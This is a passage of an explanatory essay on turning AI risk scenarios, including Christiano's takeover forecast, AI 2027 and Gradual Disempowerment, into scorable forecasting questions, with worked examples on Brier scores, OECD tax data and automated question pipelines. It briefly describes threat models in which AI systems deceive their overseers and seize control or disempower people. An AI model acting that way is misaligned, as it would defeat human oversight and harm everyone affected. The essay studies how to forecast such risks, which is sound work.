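# Turning AI risk scenarios into predictions that can be scored

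## What is missing from a scenario that cannot be scored?

A scenario is a connected account of how the future might go, usually in prose and often without probabilities. Much of the debate about the risks of artificial intelligence relies on scenarios because the events it concerns (machines far more capable than their makers, software seizing power, an economy that no longer needs people) have no past record from which to calculate a frequency. Scoring a scenario means taking claims from it that can be checked by a set date, giving each a probability, and then comparing the probabilities with what happened. Meteorologists have long scored their rain forecasts this way, and forecasting platforms (websites where people put probabilities on public questions) do the same for politics and technology. An unscored scenario may still be right, but nobody can later show whether it was.

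Paul Christiano's warning at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 is a useful example because only parts of it are precise. Christiano, who helped invent reinforcement learning from human feedback (training AI models on people's ratings of their answers), told the audience that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Field (2026) reported in *'Sock puppets'*. The deadline is clearly November 2029. But "high" could mean 10% or 90%, because a 10% chance is high for a catastrophe but not for rain, and "takeover" could mean many things.

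Christiano went on to define both words more precisely. According to *Driverless* (Wells, 2026), he defined a takeover as a situation where AI systems pursuing goals "call the shots" as humans do now, and a person who wanted to stop them would be as powerless as a private citizen facing the US military. He said it was hard to say how high the risk was, but put it at "something like a coin flip" if development goes on as fast as possible. A week later, in an interview with Dwarkesh Patel (*Paul Christiano*, 2026), he put the risk over the next year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down.

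| What a scorable claim needs | The opening sentence | What Christiano added |
|---|---|---|
| Event or quantity | "AI takeover" | AI systems pursue goals and "call the shots" |
| Threshold | None | People can no longer stop them |
| Date | Three years | Some of the risk falls within six to 12 months |
| Source that settles it | None | None |
| Probability | "High" | About 50% over three years at full speed; nearer 10% than 1% over one year |

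The full warning is much closer to a forecast than the headline was, but two gaps remain. First, the 50% depends on a condition. If governments slow development in 2027 and no takeover follows, the forecast is void rather than wrong, and for that slower world Christiano offered only the phrase "exceptionally high". Second, he didn't say who would decide whether the threshold had been crossed, or on what evidence.

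Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* turn the same needs into rules for people who submit questions to that forecasting platform. Question writers must define their terms, name a source that will still exist when the date arrives, say what happens if it doesn't, and decide borderline cases in advance. They should also apply a test that the guidelines credit to Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting: a clairvoyant who looked ahead should be able to say definitively whether the event happened. A clairvoyant would struggle with "Will an AI exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators?" because nobody has explained how to tell one AI goal from another. Christiano's takeover presents a similar problem, because a clairvoyant might see companies, ministries and AI systems all steering one another in 2029 and have to ask at what point the systems are in control.

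When a question fails, Metaculus advises authors to come at the theme with several narrower ones. In place of "Will the US decline as a world power?" they might ask whether the country loses first place in the International Monetary Fund's GDP rankings before 2050, whether the dollar stops being the leading reserve currency, and whether federal debt held by the public passes 200% of GDP. (As printed, only the GDP question has a date. A clairvoyant would send the other two back.)

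### The stories

A takeoff story covers the period in which AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues (2025) tell one in dated instalments. A fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI agents that make its own research 50% faster in early 2026 and three times as fast by January 2027. Over 2027 its systems go from doing most of a research engineer's job to surpassing humans at every task. China steals the leading American model, and both countries cut corners on safety. In *Introducing AI 2027*, co-author Scott Alexander (2025) summarises the outcome: AI with the wrong goals could move against people as early as 2030. Kokotajlo and colleagues complain that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague", and they give figures that a grader can look up, such as a 30% rise in the stock market during 2026.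 However, the story doesn't show how confident they were in it. They considered 2027 the single most likely year, but their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds, were later. Alexander suggested reading the story as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed.

Gradual disempowerment has no such climax. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, cultures and states serve people tolerably well partly because they need people to function. People influence these systems deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and also simply because firms need workers and governments need taxpayers. If AI does the work more cheaply, both kinds of influence weaken. A state funded by taxes on AI profits has less reason to represent its citizens, and companies enriched by AI can spend the money on shaping policy and opinion. This could happen without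 any AI plotting or any sudden jump in ability. Some of the relevant quantities can be measured, such as labour's share of American GDP, which has been about 60% for over a century, but Kulveit and colleagues warn that growth and apparent prosperity could mask the loss of influence. They also give no date for disempowerment and no threshold at which humanity would count as disempowered.

Stories of collapse or takeover end abruptly. AI systems seize a decisive advantage, perhaps after deceiving their overseers, or somebody uses AI to mount an attack, for instance with a new biological weapon, from which society does not recover. Christiano's November lecture belongs in this category. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die during a takeover or soon after it, and regarded even a bloodless one as the end of human self-determination. The lecture gave a more specific time horizon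 than he had two months earlier, when he spoke of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). The categories can overlap, as in *AI 2027*, a takeoff story that can end in a takeover.

### Scoring a probability

A claim with a definite answer and a stated probability is easy to score. The usual measure is the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecast of 0.8 scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it does not. Lower scores are better, and a forecaster's overall score is the average across questions.

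Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau proposed the measure because earlier ways of marking forecasts tempted forecasters to play the system. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (Brier, 1950), he wanted a rule under which it pays to report what one believes. The algebra bears him out. Let a forecaster believe that an event has probability p and announce q. The expected score is

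p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

and the second term vanishes only when q equals p. Someone who believes 80% and announces 80% expects a score of 0.16. Announcing certainty, to look bold, raises the expected score to 0.20. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper, a term that *Stable reliability diagrams for probabilistic classifiers* applies to the Brier score and to a logarithmic alternative. Counting how often a forecaster landed on the right side of 50% lacks the property, since 51% and 99% then earn the same mark.

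A good average score depends on two abilities, calibration and discrimination. A calibrated forecaster's stated probabilities match how often events happen, so about 30% of the things they call 30% likely occur. Discrimination means giving higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that do not. *Replicating the Violence Risk Appraisal Guide*, a study of a tool for predicting reoffending, measured discrimination as the chance that a randomly chosen reoffender had been placed in a higher risk class than a randomly chosen person who did not reoffend.

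Brier's own rain forecasts show how far the two can come apart. In a series of 85, rain followed only about 7% of the forecasts below 20% and about half of those at 80% or above. The forecaster could evidently tell wet periods from dry ones, and just as evidently announced rain with too much confidence. The opposite failing appears in a smaller set of ten forecasts, during which it rained three times. Anyone who had said 30% on every occasion would have been perfectly calibrated and told the public nothing about which days to carry an umbrella. That constant forecast scores 0.21, against about 0.10 for the forecasts the Weather Bureau actually made. (Brier added up the squared gaps for rain and for no rain, so his published figures, 0.42 and 0.19, are twice as large.)

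Under this measure, Christiano's coin-flip forecast of 0.5 scores 0.25 whether or not the takeover happens, so the score is informative only when compared with someone else's. A sceptic who says 2% scores 0.0004 if the three years pass without a takeover and 0.96 if one happens.

Even then, a single outcome is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose that a type of event happens 70% of the time, and that one forecaster always says 70% and another always says 60%. The better forecaster's expected advantage is 0.01 per question, while luck typically shifts the gap between their scores by about 0.09 per question. It would take about 340 independent questions for the advantage to reach twice its standard error, a common threshold for ruling out chance, and a takeover supplies only one. This is the main reason to look in the scenario for other claims that can be checked sooner and in larger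 numbers.

### Why detail persuades

Scenario writers add details to make a story concrete, and each detail gives a grader something to check. Each detail also makes the whole story less likely, although readers tend to feel that it makes the story more likely. A and B together can never be more probable than A alone. For example, ten steps that each have a 90% chance, given the steps before, have a 35% chance of all coming true.

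Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, showed this with a fictional woman named Linda. She was 31, single and outspoken, a philosophy graduate who had cared deeply about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 undergraduates whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, even though every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Some students may have taken "bank teller" to mean one who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman tried to rule out that reading by having another 119 people rate the likelihood of each statement on a scale. 82% still rated the conjunction higher.

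Their experiments on forecasts are closer to AI scenarios. In July 1982 they questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the probability of both a Russian invasion of Poland and such a suspension. The average estimates (geometric means) were 0.14% for the suspension and 0.47% for both events. Adding a cause more than tripled the estimate, even though the two events together are less likely than the suspension alone. Among 245 students, the estimates were 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people and 3.1% for a California earthquake that caused such a flood.

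Each forecaster in Istanbul saw only one version, so none contradicted themselves. That weakens the result as a proof of illogical thinking, but it makes the experiment a fair model of how people encounter scenarios. A reader of *AI 2027* sees the full chain of events without a separate statement of the outcome to compare it with. Tversky and Kahneman thought that people in this position judge how likely the effect would be given the cause, which is often quite likely, and that this raises their estimate of the chance that both happen. Much of this error does seem to come from the causal link. When they asked whether a man was more likely to have had a heart attack, or to have had one and be over 55, 58% of respondents chose the second option, compared with 29% when the heart attack and the age belonged to two unrelated men.

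The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has objected that such errors can vanish when the experimenter asks about frequencies instead of probabilities. Collins, in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, finds this argument partly persuasive. If Gigerenzer is right, an easy remedy is to ask in how many of 100 imagined futures China steals the model, and in how many of those an arms race follows. Scenarios do not present events as frequencies, however, so the objection gives little reason to expect their readers to avoid these errors.

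Sceptics of AI risk can make the opposite mistake of assuming that if a scenario is unlikely, its ending must be too. Even if the plot of *AI 2027* has only a 1% chance, a takeover could be much more likely, because it could happen in many other ways. Tversky and Kahneman noted that people also underestimate the chance of outcomes that can come about in many ways, each unlikely. Kokotajlo himself told the Lawfare podcast that the real future would probably differ from *AI 2027* in many respects.

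### Why people write scenarios anyway

Tversky and Kahneman accepted that scenarios can stimulate the imagination and establish that an outcome is feasible, but they objected to using scenarios as the main way to assess probabilities.

People who write AI scenarios mostly give reasons that don't depend on the scenarios being accurate. *Scenario Forecasting Workshop* describes a workshop where participants wrote a five-stage account of the path from the present to superintelligence. The organisers hoped the exercise would expose gaps in participants' thinking, such as an abstract view that is hard to make concrete or two beliefs that conflict, and help people explain what they mean by phrases like "slow takeoff". Nearly all of the 23 participants who answered a survey called it a good use of their time, and they generally valued the writing more than the discussion. Their answers are evidence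 that the exercise felt useful, but have no bearing on whether the scenarios were accurate.

The organisers' remaining reason was to record qualitative forecasts that could later be compared with events, and they pointed out that a scenario can also contain resolvable claims. A student group that borrowed the format tried including such claims. Its organisers dropped the step where participants used one another's scenarios to estimate the odds of superintelligence and doom, and instead asked them to predict the scores AI systems would reach on seven benchmarks by 31 January 2025. They later thought they should have used about three benchmarks or allowed much more time.

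## How is a passage of narrative turned into a question with a definite answer?

The student group attached a list of benchmarks to its story, but few scenario writers do, so someone else usually has to find the claims in the prose. That person first marks every assertion about the future, splits those that assert several things at once, and sorts the pieces by kind. They then give each piece a date, a threshold, a source and rules for odd cases. Finally, they check whether another reader understands the result the same way.

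Identifying the forecasts in a narrative is hard because writers mix them with possibilities. Kulveit and colleagues make a forecast when they write that decision-makers "will soon face pressures to reduce human involvement", although "soon" still needs a date. They also call it conceivable that AI could one day play a significant role in drafting laws. Hardly anything could prove that remark wrong, so a grader who later counts it as a success credits them with a forecast they did not make. Intelligence reports present a similar difficulty because many of their forecasts come without numbers.

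Stories run events together, so each event needs its own question. In *AI 2027*, China steals the leading American model and both countries cut corners on safety. If a single question covers both events, a "no" doesn't show which one failed to happen. The grader should still note that the story presents them together, because the theft may make the corner-cutting more likely.

What a claim still needs depends on its kind:

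| Kind of claim | Example | What the question still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Event | China steals the leading American model | Whose word counts as proof of a theft |
| Quantity | The stock market rises 30% in 2026 | An index, a first day and a last day |
| Trend | Labour's share of GDP falls towards zero | A level and a year |
| Causal claim | States that don't need workers stop representing them | A comparison with states that do need them |
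| Conditional | If AI does most of the work, it generates most of the tax | A rule for what happens if the condition is never met |

Unless a question about a trend fixes a level and a year, a supporter can always say that the predicted change is still to come. Causal claims are even harder to test, because the predicted effect may occur for some other reason, so asking only whether it occurred doesn't test the claimed cause.

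Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) give some of the most detailed instructions for fixing dates, thresholds and sources in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, which includes their prompts for AI agents that write questions. The agents had to set a start date as well as an end date, so that earlier events could not count, and to state the current value of any number in the question. They also had to rely on publications that appear regularly, never on a consultancy report that might not come out in time. Metaculus' *Question checklist* adds that writers should decide whether they want a forecast of what the source will report or of what is true. If they want the truth, they need fallback sources.

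The person who wrote a question knows what they meant by it, so they can easily miss other meanings. Bosse and colleagues had a separate agent estimate whether ten people who looked at the question and its source would agree on the outcome. A writer can test this more directly with a human reader by inventing half a dozen outcomes, some of them awkward, and asking the reader to resolve the question for each one without help. Any disagreement points to a gap in the wording. It helps if the reader believes the scenario, because a believer will also object when a question is clear but misses the point of the original sentence.

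### A worked example: labour taxes

Kulveit and colleagues argue that states "funded mainly by taxes on AI profits", rather than by taxes on their citizens' labour, "will have little incentive to ensure citizens' representation". Strictly, this sentence forecasts nothing. It describes what would happen to states funded in that way. The forecast comes elsewhere in the paper, and it is conditional: if AI systems eventually perform a large part of all labour, they will also generate a large part of tax revenue. Together the passages yield at least five claims:

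- AI systems come to do a large part of the work.
- Taxes on AI profits grow into the main source of revenue.
- Taxes on people's work shrink as a share of revenue.
- Governments then have less incentive to represent their citizens.
- Representation gets worse.

The claims about work and taxes describe trends. The claim about incentives is causal, and Kulveit and colleagues support it with the example of rentier states, which rely on income from oil or similar sources and depend less on their taxpayers.

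"Mainly" presumably means more than half, which gives a threshold. But corporate income tax from all industries supplied only 11.9% of revenue in 2023, according to the OECD's *Tax revenue trends 1965-2024* (2025), which averages the figures for the organisation's 38 mostly rich member countries. A question on whether AI profits alone will supply half of revenue by 2030 would almost certainly resolve "no" whether or not the process had begun. The OECD's classification of taxes also has no heading for AI profits. Taxes on people's work are a better starting point because governments already count them, at least roughly. In 2023, personal income tax supplied 23.7% of revenue and social security contributions, which workers and employers must pay towards pensions and similar benefits, supplied 25.5%, for a total of 49.2%.

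A complete question might look like this:

| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | Will personal income tax and social security contributions together supply less than 45.0% of tax revenue in 2030, on average across the 38 countries that belonged to the OECD in 2025? |
| Starting point | 49.2% in 2023 |
| Source | The first edition of the OECD's *Revenue Statistics* with final figures for 2030, likely to appear in late 2032 |
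| Calculation | For each country, add headings 1100 and 2000 as shares of its total tax revenue. Take the unweighted average and round to one decimal place |
| Membership | Ignore new members. Leave out countries that stop reporting, as long as 35 remain |
| Revisions | Later editions do not change the answer |
| No such edition by the end of 2033 | Use the OECD's online tax database. If that lacks the figures too, annul the question |

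Most of these clauses guard against problems in the actual data. The OECD also publishes average taxes as shares of GDP: 8.2% for personal income tax, 8.8% for social security contributions and 33.7% for all taxes. Dividing the sum of the first two by the third gives a labour share of 50.4%, more than a point higher than the average of the individual countries' shares. Either number could be described as "labour taxes as a share of revenue". The membership clause matters because personal income tax supplied about 30% of revenue in the 1980s, and roughly two points of the fall since then came from adding new countries to the average.

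The edition a question names matters too. The summary of the OECD's *Revenue Statistics 2025* (2025) puts personal and corporate income taxes at 36.4% of revenue in 2023, while the report's first chapter puts them at 35.6%. Rounding also causes discrepancies. For 2024, the OECD's *Tax revenue context* reports a rise of 0.4 points in tax as a share of GDP, while the press release for *Revenue Statistics* reports 0.3.

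The 45% threshold also needs a defence. The OECD's table lists eight years from 1990 to 2023, and labour taxes, calculated from the GDP figures, made up between 48.6% and 53.2% of revenue in all of them. A fall below 45% would therefore be a clear break with the past. But the question writer chose both 45% and 2030, and Kulveit and colleagues name neither, so a result of 46% would count against the question writer's version of the claim rather than theirs. Asking the question at 47% and 40% too would make the answer depend less on one person's choice.

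The finished question tracks something the scenario relies on, which is how much governments depend on taxing their citizens' work. It should take minutes to resolve, and the OECD's figures go back to 1965. So far they have moved in the opposite direction to the scenario. The OECD (2025) announced that labour taxes pushed revenue to a record 34.1% of GDP in 2024. Personal income tax rose as a share of GDP in 28 of the 36 countries with data, and social security contributions rose in 26. This is little evidence about AI, since governments had raised taxes on labour and real wages were recovering. Even a high figure for 2030 would be weak evidence against the scenario, because Kulveit and colleagues sketch a simplified model in which wages grow at first and collapse only later, before automation is complete.

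The question above loses much of the passage's meaning because income tax isn't the same as tax on work. *Disentangling personal income tax revenue in OECD countries* (OECD, 2025) divides the tax by source for 29 countries and finds that it raises 8.6% of GDP, with 6.0 points coming from wages and salaries. Most of the rest comes from pensions, benefits, self-employment and capital. Between 2011 and 2023, the share from employment fell in 19 of these countries, and the share from capital rose in 17 of those 19. Kulveit and colleagues describe this kind of shift, but the question can't detect it.

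A question based on the more detailed figures would also have problems. The figures omit nine members, and the American data cover only federal tax. In the Netherlands, the employment share fell from 64.2% to 56.0% in one year because owners of closely held businesses paid themselves profits ahead of a tax reform. A question about whether the share would fall below 60% would have resolved "yes" for reasons unrelated to AI.

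A government that cut income tax and raised value added tax (VAT) would lower the measure while depending on its citizens as much as before. VAT supplies 20.5% of revenue in the average OECD country, and people pay much of it out of their wages. In Chile, the measure is already 14.9%, and VAT supplies 41.6% of revenue.

The OECD average also gives every country equal weight. If AI profits accumulate in the United States, where the two labour taxes supply 63.5% of revenue, a 20-point fall in that share would lower the average by about half a point, so the United States needs its own question.

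The tax figures don't show whether governments lose interest in their citizens. Norway's figure is 45.2%, with 28.8% of its revenue from corporate tax, and few people would say it has stopped representing its voters. The claim about representation needs a separate measure, perhaps a country's score in *Freedom in the World*, an annual rating of political rights and civil liberties. A grader could then check whether scores fell further in countries where the labour share had dropped by at least five points than in others. A "yes" wouldn't establish the cause, but it would be relevant to Kulveit and colleagues' concern.

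### Who decides the hard cases?

Even when a question is carefully written, it can be unclear whether an event counts as "yes" or "no". Forecasting platforms differ mainly in who decides such cases and how closely that person must follow the question's text.

Under Metaculus' *Question writing*, the platform's administrators, not question writers, decide how a question resolves. According to an archived version of the guidelines, Metaculus would reject questions likely to take an administrator more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless the subject was important enough. Strict criteria make it possible to resolve questions that quickly, but they also produce some odd results. Read literally, the question "Will the US government nationalise an AI lab?" would resolve "yes" if the government took over General Motors for its factories and the company happened to have a research division for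 self-driving cars.

Such a mismatch cost many traders money in a market about US debt on Kalshi, an exchange for betting on events, according to a commenter on the post *Ambiguity in prediction market resolution is harmful*. Kalshi later edited the market's page to point out the problem. The commenter uses the case to show how hard it is to write exact criteria that also match the headline question, and adds that it is not uncommon for Metaculus, too, to resolve a question against the answer most people would give because of a technicality. In its checklist, Metaculus asks writers to make sure that the headline claims no more and no less than the criteria. The title "Will states stop depending on their citizens?" would not meet that standard for the tax question.

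A dispute arose on Polymarket, another betting site, over a source that routinely updates its data soon after publication. Somebody had proposed a resolution that matched the figure published at the time. Polymarket Guide's *All Precedents* puts the responsibility on the proposer, who should know how the source updates its data as well as what the rules say. It also says that the dispute system treats the criteria as the primary guide but considers the "spirit and intent" of the market. Traders therefore have to guess how much weight spirit and intent will get. A workable compromise is to let the writer's intention settle unclear wording but never overrule clear wording, even when the result is silly.

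On Manifold, where users bet with play money, the person who created a market can decide how it resolves. If the outcome only partly happened, *How bad is it to resolve a market as N/A?* recommends resolving the market to a probability, such as 75% "yes". The Brier score for a forecast of 80% is then (0.80 − 0.75)² = 0.0025. Averaging the scores for "yes" and "no" with weights of 75% and 25% instead would add 0.1875 to every forecaster's score, so their ranking would stay the same.

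Annulling a question means striking it out. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* points out that forecasters then usually get no reward for their work, which gives them less reason to take part. Annulment can also bias the scoring of AI scenarios. One question that Bosse and colleagues generated became void because a US government shutdown stopped the data collection. If a scenario predicts that institutions will decay, some of the evidence for it may disappear this way, and a grader who annuls every such question will delete the cases in which the scenario did best.

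Some claims can't be checked against a published source, such as a claim about the share of people's work in 2023 that AI could now do. For these, *AI Forecasting Infrastructure*, by Terraform and Goldhaber, proposed an AI Forecasting Resolution Council, a group of researchers with technical expertise in AI. Members would pledge to meet on a date fixed in advance and vote on the answers, without having to justify their votes. They would work from a shared dictionary of AI terms, and the project also included a database of 76 questions about AI progress. A panel can answer broader questions than a table of statistics can, but forecasters then have to predict the panel's opinion as well as the event, which is harder when votes come without reasons.

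Using a single judge takes even less work. In *Hurtling through 2026*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence (2026), the author grades ten predictions made in January about what AI could do by the end of the year. One gave a 20% chance that AI could write, from scratch, a paper good enough for a top journal or conference in mathematics or theoretical computer science. By August, AI agents had found proofs or counterexamples for more than a dozen open questions, and the author considered the prediction settled. Readers on X objected that the agents couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper. The author accepted that this made the prediction ambiguous, but judged it "beaten in spirit" because the prediction had been written mostly with the mathematics in mind.

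Producing a publishable proof and writing a publishable paper are different achievements, so splitting the claim into two in January would have avoided the argument. A 20% forecast scores 0.64 if the answer is "yes" and 0.04 if it is "no", so this one ruling shifts the average over ten predictions by 0.06, which isn't trivial. To the author's credit, the ruling went against the original forecast.

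The word "could" caused a less obvious problem, because it left unclear whether a prediction required an actual example or only a judgement that one was possible. The criteria for a capability question should specify which. The author had given an 80% chance that AI could make a decent visual novel (a simple story game) from a one-paragraph prompt, and counted this as probably achieved. The games on sale probably needed more human help than that, but the author thought a good setup would manage it. Two AI models that helped with the grading, Fable and Sol, gave different answers on a similar question, whether an AI agent had organised a child's birthday party by August. Fable's answer was that one probably had, without anyone documenting it. Sol's was that the prediction had probably not yet come true, and the author recorded it as unclear.

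Strict criteria suit scenario claims that can be checked against regularly published statistics. Claims about capability or control need a panel of judges, named before the outcome is known. The scenario's author can help explain what a sentence meant but is a poor final judge, since authors will rarely be as willing to rule against themselves as this one was.

### Questions written and resolved by AI

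Doing all this by hand takes time, so Bosse and colleagues automated it and measured how often the result went wrong. Their pipeline starts from a "seed", which can be any piece of text. They used 2,000 seeds from news articles and 500 from explanations of revenue forecasts for large American companies. For each seed, an AI agent with web access generated up to seven rough questions. Without web access, models generated nonexistent sources and questions about events that had already been postponed. Another agent then turned each rough question into a full one with background and criteria.

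Separate agents checked each question's quality, its ambiguity and whether an AI agent could resolve it. Bosse and colleagues kept only questions with the top rating on all three. Another agent made quick forecasts to identify trivial questions, but it found so few that the researchers kept them. After they removed duplicates, 1,499 of 14,073 questions remained, about 11%. All were due to resolve between 15 October and 31 December 2025. In January 2026, three agents running on Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers, and a fourth, running on Anthropic's Opus 4.5, handled any disagreements.

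| What Bosse and colleagues measured | Result | Questions examined |
|---|---|---|
| Experts rejected the question as ambiguous or otherwise flawed | 8.1% | 149 |
| Experts found it resolvable but trivial or uninteresting | 16.8% | 149 |
| The three resolving agents disagreed | 8.7% | 1,499 |
| A human expert thought it should be annulled | 3 cases, estimated rate 3.9% (1.1% to 8.4%) | 100 |
| The automatic resolution was wrong | 4 cases, estimated rate 4.9% (1.6% to 9.8%) | 100 |

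(The estimates are a little higher than the raw counts because the calculation starts from no opinion about the rate, which has the effect of adding one bad case and one good case to the sample.)

Bosse and colleagues compare their 3.9% annulment rate with a historical rate of about 8% on Metaculus and conclude that their questions are at least as good. However, the range in the table just includes 8%, and the comparison is uneven. Their questions ran for less than three months, mostly on subjects in the news, whereas a question about an AI scenario may have to stay open for years, during which sources close and definitions change. The resolver also tended not to annul questions. The Gemini agents would not have annulled any on their own, and two of the four errors were questions that should have been annulled. A low annulment rate can mean that the questions are clear, or that the resolver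 answers unclear ones anyway. The human check on 100 questions is better evidence, though it relies on one expert.

The agents did worst when they had to establish that something had not happened. A US attack on Greenland would be widely reported, but few people would hear that the US Treasury had added five Venezuela-related names to a sanctions list. The Gemini agents got that question wrong because they found no news of it. They also struggled with long PDF files and with databases that require filling in a form. AI scenarios contain many claims about similarly obscure events, such as a company secretly starting to use AI to run its own research.

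Even a small rate of error in resolving questions makes forecasters much harder to compare. In the earlier example, two forecasters say 70% and 60% about events that happen 70% of the time. If the resolver gets one answer in 20 wrong at random, "yes" is recorded only 68% of the time. The better forecaster's expected advantage then shrinks from 0.01 to 0.006 per question, and the number of questions needed to tell the two apart rises from about 340 to about 970.

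*Paper-to-Forecast* (Hillebrandt, 2026) comes closer to converting a scenario because it starts from research papers and similar texts on subjects such as biosecurity and AI governance. Its 13-stage pipeline cuts a long paper into chunks, has an agent draw ten candidate questions from the claims in each, and keeps the best two. Later, one agent reviews each surviving question as a critical expert would, another searches for cases that would break it, and a third repairs or rejects the faulty ones. The pipeline reduced more than 300 candidates from six sources to 16 questions.

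The way questions are selected is a concern, because 10% of the priority score favors sudden events over gradual change and another 10% favors questions that will resolve soon. Those weights make sense for finding urgent risks, but they would tend to exclude gradual change, which is the main subject of Kulveit and colleagues' paper.

Neither pipeline includes a measure of whether its questions preserve the meaning of the source text. Bosse and colleagues told their agents that faithfulness to the original question was desirable but less important than quality. They also told them to set numerical thresholds where the outcome was most uncertain, ideally so that forecasts fell between 30% and 70%. This is sensible for testing forecasting skill but wrong for testing a scenario. If a story has the stock market rising by 30% and an agent changes the figure to 12% to make the outcome more uncertain,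 the answer no longer tests the story. Anyone using these tools on a scenario should keep the text's own thresholds and have a person compare each finished question with its source sentence.

### Does precision cost relevance?

Bosse and colleagues' prompts recommend replacing a vague subject with one specific part of it. For "Will China and Taiwan go to war before 2027?" they suggest asking whether either side will fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours. (The example also moves the deadline to 2025, apparently by accident.) "Missile" is much easier to define than "war", but the question would resolve "no" if there were a blockade or a landing without missiles. *Types of specification problems in forecasting* calls this kind of question misaligned, because its wording may be clear but it doesn't cover what the person asking cares about. Metaculus gives a more extreme example.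 It rejects "When will the United States collapse?" as ambiguous and suggests asking for the country's *Freedom in the World* score for 2050, but a country can become less free without collapsing.

Critics can fairly say that the most important parts of AI scenarios are the hardest to turn into precise questions. The scenarios are about control, influence and incentives, and no statistical series measures any of these. A scorecard made only of precise questions might be accurate but measure something other than what the scenarios are about.

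An author's probability for the original claim may be wrong for the substitute question, so the author, or someone standing in for them, has to make a new forecast. Suppose that war has a 70% chance, and that the missile question resolves the same way as the war question 80% of the time, whether or not there is a war. The missile question then resolves "yes" 62% of the time (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2). Someone who correctly gave war a 70% chance would, on average, score worse on the missile question with that number than someone who wrongly gave war a 60% chance.

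None of this justifies vague questions, which are less relevant than they seem. "Could AI write a paper for a top mathematics journal?" looked highly relevant in January 2026, but by August its author and readers had discovered that they meant different things by it. If they had each given a probability, the scores would have compared answers to different questions.

A better reply is to ask several narrow questions with different faults, and perhaps combine them into an index. An American version of the tax question would make up for the weakness of the OECD average, and breaking down income tax by source would reveal a shift from wages to capital. This works only to the extent that the faults differ. If AI systems gained influence mainly by advising ministers, no number of tax questions would detect it. For such a claim, a panel's noisy verdict on the broad question may be more useful than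 a precise answer to the wrong one, and a grader can ask for both.

Adding more questions would not remove a bias that Planned Obsolescence identifies. The author had picked the tasks partly because they were easy to specify, and such tasks are also disproportionately easy for AI systems. The clearest result among the ten was in mathematics. The author had given an 80% chance that AI would solve the hardest problem of the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad, and several systems scored a perfect 42 out of 42 in July. AI progress in mathematics was well ahead of the author's predictions, while progress in logistics, which included the unresolved birthday party, was roughly on track. A grader who drops the unclear questions will keep mostly what AI does best, and will conclude that a takeoff is going faster than it is.

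## Which questions would tell us whether the scenario is right?

AI's perfect score at the 2026 International Mathematical Olympiad settled one of Planned Obsolescence's predictions. But it is poor evidence for a takeover, because AI would probably have done just as well in a world where people keep control. A claim can be resolvable and still have no bearing on a scenario. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more probable the answer is if the scenario is right than if it is wrong, and Bayes' rule uses that comparison to calculate how much to change our belief.

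Let S mean that the scenario is right and E that some event happens, and read the vertical bar as "given". Bayes' rule then says:

P(S | E) = P(S) × P(E | S) / P(E)

P(not S | E) = P(not S) × P(E | not S) / P(E)

Dividing one equation by the other removes P(E):

P(S | E) / P(not S | E) = [P(S) / P(not S)] × [P(E | S) / P(E | not S)]

The odds on the scenario after the event (the posterior odds) equal the odds before it (the prior odds) times the likelihood ratio.

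Suppose a reader gives a scenario a 10% chance of being right, or odds of 1 to 9, and an event has an 80% chance of happening if the scenario is right. If the event has a 60% chance when the scenario is wrong, the likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 1.33, and the reader's belief in the scenario rises only to about 13% if the event happens. If the event has a 5% chance when the scenario is wrong, the ratio is 16, the odds become 16 to 9, and belief rises to 64%. The difference comes entirely from how likely the event is if the scenario is wrong.

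The reader must also lower their belief if the event does not happen. Today's belief has to equal the average of the two possible later beliefs, weighted by the chance of each answer:

P(S) = P(E) × P(S | E) + P(not E) × P(S | not E)

With a ratio of 1.33, the event has a 62% chance overall (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.6), and belief in the scenario falls to 5.3% if it doesn't happen. The average of 12.9% and 5.3%, weighted by the chance of each outcome, is the original 10%, as it should be. With a ratio of 16, belief falls to 2.3% if the event doesn't happen. So if China's theft of an American model would support *AI 2027*, the absence of any such theft must make the story less likely.

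The chance of the event if the scenario is wrong is the hard number to estimate, because a scenario can be wrong in many ways. *AI 2027* would be wrong if AI progress stalled, and also if progress was as fast as predicted but people stayed in control. Suppose these alternatives are equally likely, and the event is AI taking over most of the research at a leading company. The event might have an 80% chance under the scenario, 5% if progress stalls, and 80% if progress is fast but people stay in control. Its chance if the scenario is wrong is then 42.5%. Dividing 80% by 42.5% gives a ratio of 1.9, which would raise a reader's belief in the scenario from 10% to 17%. A reader who considered only the stall would raise it to 64%.

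### Value of information

A high likelihood ratio is not enough to make a question useful, because the event may be so improbable that the answer will almost certainly be "no". McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024), in *Conditional Trees*, therefore rank questions by their value of information, which also takes the chance of each answer into account. They did the work for the Forecasting Research Institute, a group that studies how to make and use forecasts. Their notation has an "ultimate question" U, such as whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100, and a nearer question c that might shift someone's view of it:

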